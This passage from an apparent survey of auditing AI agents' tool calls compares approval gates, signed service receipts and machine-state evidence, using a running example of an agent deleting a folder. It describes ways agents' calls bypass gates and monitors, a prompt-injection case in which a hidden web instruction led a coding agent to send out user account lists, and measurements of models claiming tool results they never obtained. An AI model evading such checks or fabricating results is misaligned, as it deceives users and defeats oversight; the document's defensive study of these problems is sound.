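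The folder example shows another limit of pattern matching: Aegis has no pattern to detect that Ana did not ask for the deletion. Its text scan would find nothing that looks like an attack in the path `reports/old`, so Aegis would hold the deletion only if the tool's name or one of the operator's rules marked it as risky.

### When a tool changes after approval

A gate can also apply an old approval to a tool that has since changed. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a real case. Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on the user's machine, had a tool that accepted a command and a time limit. The next version also accepted `shell`, the program that interprets the command. The update was backward compatible, but it let the agent choose the interpreter, and a rule about which commands are safe depends on which interpreter runs them.

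SchemaCaps is a proxy that relays messages between the client and a local MCP server. It ties each approval to the tool schema the user accepted. When the server publishes a new schema, the proxy keeps the approval only if it can verify that no argument accepts values it previously rejected. Otherwise it hides the tool from the model and asks the user again. The proxy also checks each call against the accepted schema and records each decision as a signed receipt in a hash chain.

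These checks add 0.47 milliseconds per call. Deciding about a changed schema takes longer, with a median of 22 milliseconds and a worst case of 10.5 seconds, but the proxy does this only once per change.

Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers to see how often tools change in this way. They found 580 schema changes that kept old calls valid, and 412 of these let some argument accept new values. Most were minor, but at least 76 added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs. The serious cases were concentrated in a few servers, so the figures show that the problem exists but not how common it is in general. The researchers also surveyed eight MCP clients, libraries and scanners. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked the user to re-approve a tool after it was widened.

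The drawback is that users have to answer more questions. Over the 21 months of releases, SchemaCaps would have required 645 new approvals of existing tools, compared with 1,197 under a simpler rule that requires approval after every schema change. Ameur and colleagues admit that with 645 requests, people may still be tempted to click "yes" without reading.

A receipt tied to a schema shows an auditor which version of a tool the user accepted, but not what that version did. Suppose Ana approved a delete tool that moved files to the recycling bin, and an update made it erase them permanently. If the tool still takes a single path, its schema is identical and the proxy does not detect the change. Ameur and colleagues exclude this case, as well as a compromised client. Their log can reveal edits and missing final entries, but not whether a client shows different people different copies.

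### Signed mandates and checked claims

A gate's record is more useful in a dispute if it also shows who set the rules. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes that the person or organisation behind an agent sign a mandate, a machine-readable document modelled on the delegation of authority in civil law. The mandate names the agent, the tools it may use, the limits on their arguments and the period of validity. It also marks each permission as automatic, subject to confirmation or forbidden.

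Ana's mandate might let the agent delete folders inside `/home/ana/reports` until the end of the year, with confirmation each time. For call 41, the gate would verify her signature and check the date and path against the mandate. It would then send the call to a person for confirmation, along with the clause that requires it. The gate denies anything the mandate does not cover. No model takes part in the decision, so an auditor with the same mandate and call can work out what the gate should have decided.

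The gate is a proxy for MCP traffic, and the tool servers behind it accept connections only from the proxy. It logs each decision in a hash chain, with a reference to the mandate and the outcome of every check. It also regularly gets an outside timestamp for the log, though Racioppi notes that an operator could still suppress entries before the next timestamp. If Ana claims that nobody asked her, the company could produce her signed mandate, and she could point to its confirmation clause and demand the matching log entry.

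Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports only targets, no measurements. One target is a log entry for every call that the tool servers observe, even when parts of the gate crash and restart. A test of that target would be more relevant to an auditor than any of the Aegis results.

A mandate limits what an agent may do in general, but a permitted call can still be wrong for the task. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires the model to submit a structured explanation with each call, stating the purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the risk and any untrusted material the model had read. The gate treats these statements as unproven and compares them with facts the server holds independently, such as a record of the user's request. A matching explanation never gives the model extra permission. The gate blocks the call if the explanation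 contradicts those facts, and refers it to a person if a fact is missing.

For numerical limits, the check has the form

limit in the call ≤ limit in the explanation ≤ limit in the user's request

Suppose the delete tool takes a maximum number of files, and the server has recorded that Ana's request covers up to 20. A call for 12 files passes if the number in its explanation is also 12. A call for 50 fails even if its explanation matches, because the request allows only 20.

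Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction. A gate that accepted any written justification allowed 60 of the 96, and one that checked only the format allowed 55. The full check allowed none. Zhu and Wang derived the correct answers from the same rules that the gate implements, so this result shows that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules catch real attacks. In a second test, the gate stopped all 48 contradictory calls before they reached a system that drafts actions but never executed any. Zhu and Wang did not test the later step, in which a person approves a draft.

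Some real models had trouble with the explanations. Four models made 96 first attempts, and the gate's decision matched the expected one in 71. Two models got every attempt right, while a third got only 7 of 24, mostly because its output was malformed. The gate allowed none of the 64 attempts it should have denied. The errors are safe in that sense, but they create extra work for the people who review held calls.

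### Calls that go around the gate

All these gates depend on Anderson's second requirement, that every call passes through them. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not defend against calls made outside the modified SDK. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims that an MCP proxy can have all three of Anderson's properties, provided the deployment leaves no other path to the tools. That condition is hard to meet on a user's computer, because a coding agent may have its own shell tool as well as the MCP servers behind the proxy, and a shell command can do almost anything the user can.

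*Governed MCP* (2026) shows how easily a developer can overestimate a gate's coverage, even when the system is designed around the gate and the developer can inspect all of it. The first version claimed that a gate built into an experimental operating system checked all 123 paths from the agent to the system. The author withdrew the claim after a new count found 59 paths, of which the gate checked 43.

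A gate can also record a call but miss its effects. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where the client hands calls to tools sees only the actions that the agent declares. Suppose the model issues a call to run `tidy.sh`, a script that deletes `reports/old`. The gate records a request to run a script, and the word "delete" may not appear in the arguments.

Moving the gate closer to the operating system solves this problem. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system's core (the kernel). It evaluates each one before the kernel acts, so it can refuse the deletions and let the rest of the script run. The record then contains the actual file operations, but it may lack the reason for them unless the gate links them to the tool call. AgentBouncer uses the tool call as context for its decisions.

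It also relies on a language model to judge whether an operation is necessary and safe. This conflicts with the requirement that people can test the monitor completely. *Ring-0 by Default* also warns that a model in this role still reads text that the agent controls.

The gate's position therefore determines what it can record. The table below shows the differences for `tidy.sh`. The last row describes the gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which runs on a different machine from the agent.

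| Position of the gate | Example | Record when the agent runs `tidy.sh` | What avoids the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the client's SDK | Aegis | A request to run the script | Calls that do not use the modified library |
| Between the client and an MCP server | SchemaCaps | The same request, if the shell tool belongs to that server | The client's built-in tools |
| Between programs and the kernel | AgentBouncer | A request to delete each file | Programs that the agent's tools did not start |
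| On another machine | *aiAuthZ* | The request, if the client sends it there | Tools that the client runs without asking |

### A gate on the user's own machine

Each gate in the first three rows has at least one part on Ana's laptop, and that part shares the laptop's weaknesses. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, warned that nobody can guarantee the integrity of a monitor that someone can alter "either programatically or manually". Ana can alter the part on her laptop in both ways if she has an administrator account, and malware with the same rights could alter it without her noticing. Anderson's design also assumed physical security, which an Air Force computer room could provide, but a laptop's owner has no reason to secure it against herself.

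An agent that can run its own code in the same process as a gate might bypass it, even if the gate's logic is provably correct. *Agenra* (2026) describes a gate whose core has machine-checked proofs that its functions behave as specified, which is about as close as current work gets to Anderson's third requirement. But the core relies on a boundary inside an ordinary Python program, and that boundary does not isolate it from arbitrary Python code.

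A gate on a server avoids these weaknesses but has less information. In Zhu and Wang's design, the server compares the call with facts it already holds. For `reports/old`, it has no data on how many files the folder contains or where the relative path leads. Under their rules, a call with a missing fact goes to a person, so many local calls would need review. The laptop could supply the facts, but the server would then be checking one unverified statement from the client against another.

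### Credentials and sandboxes

Supporters have a good answer to bypasses, which is to give the gate something the action needs. *aiAuthZ* lists three defenses, from weakest to strongest. The first is a program that scans the client's configuration and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with those behind the gate. The second puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gate, without access to the host's files. In the third, only the gate holds the passwords and access keys, and it adds them to each request it approves, so a tool that bypasses the gate has no key to use.

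*Caging the Agents* (2026) applies the third method to AI agents in healthcare. An audit had found keys scattered through configuration files, and the new design moves them to a separate program that forwards the agents' requests. A compromised agent can still send requests through that program, but it cannot steal the keys. The program also limits the destinations, size and number of requests.

In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), the broker also issues a temporary credential after each decision. On Amazon's cloud platform, the shortest available lifetime is 900 seconds, so a stolen credential could be used within its limits for up to 15 minutes. The design for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines, offers more protection because the target itself rejects any change that lacks a mark matching an entry in the broker's ledger. A change without a record should therefore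 fail.

This works well for remote effects. If the gate alone has the key to Ana's cloud storage, a script on the laptop cannot delete the remote copy of `reports/old` without going through the gate. The gate's log then covers every deletion made with that key. Ana could still delete files through the provider's website, and so could an agent that controls her browser, because the browser is already logged in. To cover browser tools, the gate would also have to take over the login session.

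Local files are harder to protect because no key controls access to them. The operating system lets any program that runs under Ana's account delete her reports. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) demonstrates a kernel rule that lets a tool process connect only to the gate. That rule stops unapproved emails but not local deletions, which need no network. The isolated setup in *aiAuthZ* protects the files by giving the agent no access to them, which also means the agent cannot tidy the laptop.

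A compromise is to let the agent work on a copy of the folder inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that its programs cannot leave. The gate then applies the approved changes to the real files, so neither the agent nor a script it runs can delete `reports/old` without going through the gate. *Kairos* supports part of this idea, since it treats changes to stored data as effects that a monitor can hold back, whereas a message to an outside party cannot be undone once sent.

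But the gate now deletes the files itself, which makes it the client runtime for this call. It protects Ana from a misbehaving agent, and its record is probably reliable for that purpose. It does not resolve her dispute with the company, because the gate still runs on her laptop and its code comes from a vendor. The rule in *Bounded Agents* would help, since a copy of each decision would leave the laptop before the deletion. However, Ana's agent could then not delete anything while she is offline.

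### A decision is not an effect

Even a gate that nothing can bypass records what it decided, which may differ from what happened. If the gate allowed call 41 at 14:02:15, its entry would be the same whether the laptop deleted all 12 files, deleted all but one locked file, or lost power before deleting any. An auditor who reads "allowed" as "deleted" would be wrong in two of these three cases.

A gate that relays the tool's reply can log that reply too. Mandato's proxy relays results, and Racioppi writes that it logs them, although the published format of a log entry has no field for results. A logged result would still be only the tool's own report, which is no more reliable in the gate's log than in the conversation.

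A refusal is stronger evidence than an approval. When AgentBouncer denies a system call, the kernel never carries it out, so the entry shows that this attempt deleted nothing. If the folder disappears anyway, either something else deleted it or the gate failed. An "allowed" entry doesn't show whether the call deleted anything, so the auditor has to look for the effect elsewhere.

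## Third view: the service that receives the call should sign for it

Some client-executed calls reach a computer that neither the user nor the agent's operator controls. Suppose Ana asks her agent to email a report to a customer. The client runtime on her laptop runs the email tool, which sends a request to her mail provider. A gate's log would show only that the gate let the request through, but the provider knows whether it received the request and how it responded. Supporters of the third view want the provider to state this in a signed receipt.

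### Why the receiver should write the record

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that the party whose conduct is recorded should not write the record. This is also the main objection to the first view, and Figuera applies it to most monitoring products, because they collect their data inside the agent's process or on the operator's servers. Figuera would instead have the record written by a party that was present but independent, like a notary at a contract signing. The service that receives the call fits this description.

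Someone who takes over Ana's laptop can alter the client's log or a gate installed there, but cannot produce the mail provider's signature. Figuera assumes an attacker who controls the agent, the operator's servers and the network path, but has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's private key. At least one service the agent calls must also be honest.

### How Sello produces a receipt

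Figuera's protocol, Sello, relies on the authorization token, a piece of data that a program presents to show that it may use a service. For Ana's email, Sello would work as follows.

1. The issuer of the token adds Ana's public encryption key to it and signs the whole token.
2. The email tool sends its request to the mail provider along with the token. The provider verifies the issuer's signature and reads Ana's key from the token.
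3. The provider sends the email or refuses to.
4. The provider hashes the request and its own response, and fills in the body of the receipt.
5. It encrypts the body with Ana's key and signs the result with its own.
6. It submits the receipt to a public log named in the token. The log returns a proof that it has included the entry.

The signature on the token prevents a compromised agent from substituting another encryption key, since any change to the token would invalidate it. Figuera writes the finished receipt as a formula:

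receipt = COSE_Sign1(HPKE.Seal(body), service key)

HPKE.Seal is a standard way to encrypt data with a public key, in this case Ana's, so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. COSE_Sign1 is a standard envelope for data with a single signature, which the provider makes with its private key. The signature also covers the envelope's readable header, which identifies the provider's key and the log and contains a hash of the token. The encrypted body has six required fields and one optional one.

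| Field | Content for Ana's email |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A name derived from the token's hash |
| Action type | The kind of call, such as "tools/call" |
| Input hash | A hash of the request the provider received |
| Output hash | A hash of the provider's response |
| Result status | "Success", "error" or "denied" |
| Timestamp | The time on the provider's clock |
| Service-defined fields (optional) | Anything the provider adds, such as a message number |

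These fields do not cover the whole lifecycle of a call. "Denied" means the provider refused the request, and no required field records whether Ana approved it. The input hash may also differ from the digest of the model's arguments, because the email tool can add a sender address or convert the attachment before contacting the provider. To match the receipt to a call in the client's log, an auditor would need a copy of the outgoing request or a call identifier in the optional field.

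To find her receipts, Ana hashes the same token and searches the log for entries with that hash in the header. She checks the log's proof, looks up the provider's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the body. To read the body, anyone else needs her private key or, according to Sello's documentation, a viewing key that she delegates. So the company that runs the agent can't read a receipt that might clear it unless Ana cooperates. Figuera suggests encrypting receipts to a regulator as well as the owner. The same method could give the company a copy, but Sello does not yet include this method.

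Ana also has to trust whoever issues the token. If the company issues it, the company could create a second token without telling her and use it for some of the calls. The provider would sign accurate receipts for those calls, but Ana could not search for them without the second token, and the company could have put its own encryption key in that token.

Someone who steals the provider's signing key can forge receipts. Sello rejects any receipt added to the log after the provider revoked the key. It uses the log's timestamp to check this, because the thief can write any timestamp in the receipt's body.

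### What a receipt costs

Figuera timed the cryptography on an Apple M2 laptop, in ten runs of 1,000 receipts each. The median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. A service that handles 1,000 calls a second would need a little under half of one processor core to create the receipts. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes, whatever the size of the email. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

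The cryptography clearly adds little overhead, but these tests used a mock log inside the same program, so they did not measure the time needed to reach or search a public log. Figuera notes that Rekor, the public log chosen as a reference for Sello, may not support searches by token hash without extra infrastructure. The documentation for Sello's June 2026 release lists verifying live Rekor proofs as future work.

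### When a receipt is missing

A receipt would be most useful when the client's log has a "started" record without an outcome, for example because the power failed just after the client sent an email. A "success" receipt from the email provider would show that the request arrived and that the provider reported success. The runtime could then avoid sending the email again.

Without a receipt, the runtime still can't conclude that the email was never sent. Figuera recommends that services respond to the agent at once and submit the receipt in the background, so a provider could send the email and crash before its receipt reached the log. atrib, a similar package for MCP servers, follows the rule that a recording failure must never interfere with the tool. If its signing key is missing, the tools keep working and the package prints one warning. By default, atrib records only successful calls,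 so a missing record could mean that the call failed, never arrived or ran without being recorded.

By contrast, the gateway in *Bounded Agents* refuses any action it cannot record. That rule may suit a company controlling its own agents, but a mail provider would have to stop sending its customers' emails whenever a log was down. As a compromise, atrib has an optional mode in which the server signs the request before running the tool and signs a linked record of the outcome afterwards. After a crash, the first record would show that the request had arrived, but the tool still runs if signing the request fails.

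Receipts also cannot reveal calls to services that don't issue them. A compromised agent could send the report through another mail provider, and Ana's search would find nothing. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the protocol's most fundamental limitation. Under one proposed remedy, chosen services would issue a receipt every few seconds even if the agent hasn't called them, so a gap would show that someone was blocking receipts. This remedy would not expose a call to a service outside that group.

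A receipt is also only as reliable as the service that signs it. If the service colludes with the agent's operator, it can sign for an email that it never sent, and the receipt will pass every check. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services. A real purchase might leave receipts from a shop, a payment company and a courier, and to fake one, all three would have to issue false receipts. An email may involve only one service, so Ana would have nothing to compare its receipt with. The risk is greater if the same company runs both the agent and the mail service, because the service is then not independent of the operator.

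### Two signatures on one record

A receipt signed only by the receiver leaves room for a dispute about what the client sent. Signet, an open-source signing toolkit, lets both sides sign. *Is that MCP request actually from your AI agent*, by Signet's maintainer, willamhou, gives the example of an agent that orders something for 100 while the server claims to have received 10,000. The agent's signature alone doesn't show what the server received.

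When both sides sign, the agent's side first signs a hash of the order. The server compares the order it received with that hash and can reject a mismatch before it acts. If they match, the server carries out the order and signs a record that contains the agent's receipt and a hash of its own response. If the agent signed for 100, the server can't later claim that it signed for 10,000. But a server that confirmed an order for 100 and charged 10,000 would still leave a valid record, because its signature covers only its response.

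Signet's second signature does not always come from an outside party. According to Prismer-AI's *signet*, the toolkit offers co-signed responses for developers who "control both sides" and includes a local proxy that signs for both the agent and the server, by default with a temporary server key. An auditor who sees two valid signatures therefore has to find out who held the second key. Figuera's comparison of receipt systems lists Signet as lacking receiver signatures, which fits the local proxy. The accompanying text, however, describes a Signet server that signs with its own key, which fits a separately run server.

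xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, proposes a different pair of signers. The format is only a proposal, in an individual's Internet-Draft. The program that ran the tool signs first, and the party that delegated the call can add a second signature over the same nine fields. These include hashes of the task and the result, whether the call succeeded and how long it took. The mail provider would not have to take part, which makes the format easier to adopt but removes the outside observer.

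The three designs leave different evidence when someone refuses to sign.

| Design | Missing signature | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sello | The receiving service's | No receipt |
| Signet | The server's | A signed request, with no evidence that it arrived |
| Signet | The agent's | No co-signed receipt, though the server can refuse to run the call |
| XAIP | The delegating party's | A valid receipt that represents one party's claim |
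| XAIP | The executing program's | No valid receipt |

In XAIP, a missing second signature is hard to interpret. The delegating party may have rejected the contents, or the executing program may never have requested the signature. Someone may also have removed it later, which is possible because the first signature does not cover the second. xkumakichi warns that a dishonest executor can invent single-signature receipts, and calls it a "security mistake" to treat them like co-signed ones. Two signatures still do not show that the delegating party checked the result, and two signers under the same operator do not count as two observers.

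A party is most likely to withhold its signature when the record would count against it, as with a shop that has charged the wrong amount, so it helps to obtain a signature earlier. x402, a protocol for automated payments over the web, has an optional extension for this, described in *Signed Offers & Receipts*. The server signs its terms when it asks for payment and signs a receipt when it delivers. A buyer who never gets the receipt still has the signed offer.

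### Why a service would sign

The mail provider would have to do the work of signing, while Ana would get most of the benefit. Figuera reports that no services had adopted Sello by May 2026 and says they had no reason to. Writing the code is a small part of the work, since Sello's documentation shows a developer adding receipts to a tool with a few lines. The service also has to protect and replace its signing keys and publish its identity, and it gives its customers evidence they could use against it in a dispute.

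*A tamper-evident audit trail for every MCP tool call*, in which Vouched promotes its own software, argues that receipts benefit a server operator even if no client reads them, because they expose later changes to the server's stored records. Signing does protect the operator from a database administrator who lacks the key, but an operator who has the key could change a record and sign it again, and nobody would notice unless someone outside had kept the original. Vouched concedes that most general agent frameworks will wait for a legal mandate, a contract requirement or a default setting in a major development kit.

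MCP does not yet provide such a default. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, credits the July release with better permission controls and tracing, but notes that neither proves to an outsider what happened. Siddique promotes a gateway that signs records of tool calls, but the gateway does not yet cover the tool server's side.

Figuera suggests three ways to give services an incentive to sign. One is higher prices, which services that sign might be able to charge, but only if customers value receipts enough to pay for them. Another is a legal mandate, which would be more forceful. Figuera cites the logging and record-keeping rules for high-risk AI systems in the European Union's AI Act. But those rules cover the AI system and the organisation that deploys it, so a regulator would need a further rule to make an ordinary mail provider sign.

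Payment looks more promising, because a seller already has to confirm what it sold. In Machine Payments Protocol's *Protocol overview*, the server returns a receipt with the resource the client paid for. Ryan, Moxey and colleagues (2026) have submitted the core of this protocol as an Internet-Draft, *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme*. They work at Stripe and Tempo Labs, so the proposal has commercial backing. Figuera proposes releasing the money only after the service has issued its receipt. This could work for purchases, but many consequential calls, including Ana's email, involve no per-request payment.

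### A deletion that no service receives

The folder example shows the limits of this view. When the client runtime deletes `reports/old`, it asks the laptop's own operating system to remove 12 files. No outside service receives the request, so none can sign for it. Better incentives or universal adoption of signing would not change this.

A developer could add Sello to the local filesystem server, since Figuera counts MCP servers among the services that can sign. The receipt would pass every check, but the signing key would be on Ana's laptop, under the control of the same people and programs as the client's log. Publishing the receipt would stop anyone from quietly changing it later, but it would not make the original statement more reliable.

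Under the XAIP proposal, the laptop could sign as the executor, and the agent service could co-sign as the party that delegated the deletion. If both kept a copy of the signed record, neither could later claim that the call named a different folder or that the laptop reported a different result. But the agent service would be signing a result it could not check. Ana could also object that the company wrote the client software and so may have controlled both keys.

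A cloud storage provider that mirrors the folder could sign for the 12 deletions in its own copy, but the synchronisation program sends them under Ana's usual login. The agent's token never reaches the provider, so the receipt would be the same if Ana had emptied the folder by hand.

Browser calls have a similar problem with identity. Suppose the agent fills in a hotel's booking form in a browser where Ana is already logged in. The hotel could sign for the contents of the form and the time it arrived, which would settle what was booked. But its server receives Ana's session, not an agent token, so the hotel may be unable to tell whether she or the agent submitted the form. To tell them apart, the hotel would have to give the agent separate credentials.

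| Call run on the laptop | Outside receiver | What its receipt could establish |
|---|---|---|
| A local program sends an email through an API | The mail provider | The request it received and how it responded |
| The browser submits a booking form | The hotel | The booking, but not who submitted it, unless the agent has its own credentials |
| The client deletes a synchronised folder | The storage provider | The deletions in its own copy, but not their cause |
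| The client deletes a folder that exists only on the laptop | None | Nothing |
| The client reads the clipboard or edits a local file | None | Nothing |

A single call can fall into more than one row. If `tidy.sh` uploads a backup of `reports/old` before deleting it, the storage provider can sign for the upload. Its receipt would help Ana recover her files, but only the laptop could show whether the script then deleted them.

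## Fourth view: the machine and its changed state are the evidence

When a client deletes a folder that exists only on the laptop, such as `reports/old`, no outside service can sign a record of the deletion. An auditor can still check the disk for the folder without trusting the model, the client runtime or a gate. Supporters of the fourth view want an audit to start from files, processes and database rows, and to treat everything else as claims about them.

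Their case is strong because the effect is what most people care about. Ana wants to know what happened to her 12 files, and only checking the disk can show whether they are gone. Her approval, a gate's "allowed" entry and a success message could all be genuine even if the files are still there, and the files could be gone without any of those records existing.

### Actions that never ran

The simplest reason to check the machine is that a model sometimes reports a result without running any tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often this happens with 13 models and simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The study's rule flags a run if the agent obtained no tool output but its final answer asserts an action or result that should have come from a tool. It does not flag refusals, empty answers, unfilled placeholders or statements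 of intent.

| Model | Runs | Runs without a tool call | Runs with a fabricated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 126 | 42.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 190 | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 81 | 18.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 12 | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 78 | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 120 | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 30 | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 28 | 10.5% |
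| o3-mini | 50 | 6 | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 60 | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 2 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 1 | 0.0% |

The rates are probably too low for this setup, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged, but they don't carry over to other setups. Gurram's test program accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same response and gave priority to the answer, so the run ended before the tool started. This explains 462 of the 469 runs without a tool call among the proprietary models. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this setup, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. All 13 models are also fairly old.

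A smaller test suggests that the simulated tools did not cause the fabricated results. On the same 80 tasks, four OpenAI models fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real tools.

People miss these fabrications too. Three annotators labelled a sample of runs by comparing each answer with a description of the task, and the majority accepted eight answers for which no tool had run. If a model falsely told Ana that it had deleted `reports/old`, she could find out by opening the folder. A false weather report would be harder to catch this way because reading a forecast changes nothing on the laptop, so the auditor still needs a log for calls that only read.

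### When a tool reports success without the effect

A tool can also run and report success without achieving anything. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei system for agents that control physical devices. Each device action has a contract that states when the agent may use it, what effect it should have, which observations establish that effect, and what may happen if something goes wrong. The system logs a device's success message but doesn't count it as progress. For example, the contract for a heater requires three consecutive readings from a separate sensor to establish that the heater reached its target. A similar contract for call 41 could require a fresh listing of `reports/old`, taken by a program other than the delete tool.

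Li and colleagues tested this in a simple simulator under 17 conditions, such as missing evidence, stale evidence and evidence about the wrong object. A system that forwarded every call directly accepted two tasks as complete with the goal unmet and improperly repeated ten actions, while ADF-EA made neither mistake. ADF-EA also finished all 14 tasks that the test allowed to finish, each with adequate evidence, compared with 11 for direct forwarding. Li and colleagues wrote the conditions themselves, ran each one once and used no language model in this comparison, so it mainly confirms that the rules work as designed.

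This strictness can leave a task unfinished even when the agent's action succeeded. In three simulated household tasks, the agent put an object in a container, but the system could not obtain evidence of this. ADF-EA blocked all four attempts to repeat the action. It also withheld the next step, closing the container, so all three tasks ended unfinished.

Li and colleagues also prove that in some cases a program cannot guarantee the right outcome. Suppose a program tries to send an email that must go out exactly once, and the provider offers no way to recall it or recognise a duplicate. If the program cannot observe whether the email went out, retrying may send a duplicate, and not retrying may leave the email unsent. State is therefore useful as evidence only if someone can read it.

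### Recording beneath the agent

A folder listing shows that files are gone, but not which program removed them. A recorder in the operating system can identify the program because, like AgentBouncer, it monitors the file operations of a script such as `tidy.sh`, not just the call that started it.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder of this kind built with eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. The recorder collects two streams of events. One contains the agent's messages to and from the model, read inside the agent's encryption library, where they are in plain text. The other contains kernel events such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a server. The recorder needs no changes to the agent's code.

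AgentSight then has to work out which system events belong to which model response. It uses three signals:

1. **Process lineage.** It records which program started which, so it can trace a script's actions back to the agent.
2. **Time.** It looks for events in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response.
3. **Arguments.** It looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the response in the system events.

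A second language model checks the combined trace for suspicious activity. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, from which the second model identified the attack. Across three programming tasks, the recorder slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals "definitively establish causal relationships", but they do not report how often the matches are correct. Call 41 would be hard to match. Ana took eight seconds to approve it, so the deletion fell far outside the time window. If the client runtime deleted the files itself, the process lineage would lead only to the runtime, which may handle many calls. The argument `reports/old` might match, unless the model had called `tidy.sh` instead. The recorder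 would also have to watch the kernel requests that remove files, which Zheng and colleagues do not include in their examples.

With a hosted agent, the recorder may capture only the proposed call, because the laptop exchanges messages with the agent service, not the model.

A recorder called a "kernel" does not necessarily observe actions directly. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware, and presents PunkGo, a "sovereignty kernel", to provide it. According to Zhang, PunkGo is an ordinary program outside the operating system's kernel, although Figuera describes its setting as one where the owner can observe every action at the kernel level. The agent performs the action, then submits an exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the submission's format, but not whether the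 hashes refer to real content.

PunkGo protects the submissions it receives well. It arranges them in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets someone verify one entry without reading the whole log. With 10,000 entries, the proof for one entry is 448 bytes. Recording an action takes at most about 1.3 milliseconds. But PunkGo would have no entry if an agent deleted `reports/old` without reporting it, and would have a valid entry if an agent falsely reported the deletion. Its evidence is therefore closer to the first view than to the fourth.

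### What hardware attestation proves

Zhang excludes attackers with full administrator rights, who could stop PunkGo, edit its database and rebuild the tree. As future work, Zhang suggests protecting the recorder with processor features, such as Intel's SGX and TDX, and with remote attestation.

Attestation lets an outsider check which software a machine loaded. In one form, called measured boot, the computer hashes each piece of software before starting it and stores the hashes in a security chip. In another, the processor runs a program in an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The check works roughly as follows:

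1. The auditor sends the machine a fresh random number, so that it cannot replay an old answer.
2. The hardware signs this number together with the hashes of the loaded software, using a key that a trusted party, usually the manufacturer, has certified.
3. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of a version they have examined.

An enclave can also include its own public key in the signed statement. If the matching private key never leaves the enclave, the auditor can later recognise log entries that the enclave signed.

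This would help detect the modified client that deletes nothing and reports success, because its hash would differ from the published version's. Ana could also check whether the company gave her the same software that an independent expert had reviewed. But a matching hash doesn't mean the software is correct. If the published version reports 12 deletions when one file is locked, the attested copy will do the same.

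Attestation also does not protect the enclave's inputs. Ana's click reaches the enclave through the operating system, so a malicious program could imitate it. The enclave would then accurately record and sign the input it received, even though Ana never gave her approval.

The effects are just as uncertain, because an enclave cannot delete files by itself. It has to call the operating system, which could return "success" and leave the files in place. Attestation also does not stop Ana from running a second, unattested client beside the first. Measured boot covers the operating system as well, but its startup measurements do not cover changes an administrator makes later. An attested PunkGo would still record whatever the agent submitted, true or not.

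### State before and after a call

The most direct method is to inspect the relevant state just before a call and again just after it. For call 41, a checker would list the files in `reports/old` with their sizes, permissions and content hashes, let the deletion run, and make a second list. The difference between the lists is the observed effect.

*AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) describes a system of the same name that runs agents in simulated business environments and saves the initial state, the final state, the events in between and the tool receipts as evidence. The system stores each item under its own hash and ties the items to a particular run, agent and task specification.

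Comparing the state before and after a request is useful even when nothing changes. In one run, an agent working for a user named Alice tried to close a support ticket in the name of "audit". The environment rejected the request, and the state hashes before and after it were identical. The agent then tried again in Alice's name and succeeded. Checking only the final state would have missed the first attempt, and treating every request as an action would have counted a violation that never took effect.

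Gao tested the checks on 30 completed runs. AgentEval and a separately written checker gave the same result for every run: 23 passes, 2 failures and 5 unknowns. In the five unknown cases, the agent had asked for clarification and never received it, so it was not possible to determine from the evidence what the agent should have done. A check that considered only the goal classified all five as failures.

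In a second experiment, more relevant to an auditor, Gao altered 48 copies of the evidence. A check of the hashes alone accepted 36 of them because their content was intact, though it no longer belonged with the run, the specification or some other part of the assessment. The full check rejected all 48. In the folder example, someone could present a genuine listing of `reports/old` from the wrong day. Its hash would be valid, so the listing also needs a time, a machine, a full path and the identifier of call 41. Gao controlled the environment that captured the evidence, but on Ana's laptop the auditor would also have to trust the program that made the listing.

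### Knowing where to look

A comparison of two folder listings works only if the checker chose the right folder. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide what to inspect. The model first reads the task, the initial screenshot and the list of actions, and writes a checklist for successful and safe execution. It has no tools at this stage and does not see the agent's reasoning, which might contain false claims. A second stage investigates the machine with shell commands, Python code, the graphical interface and saved screenshots.

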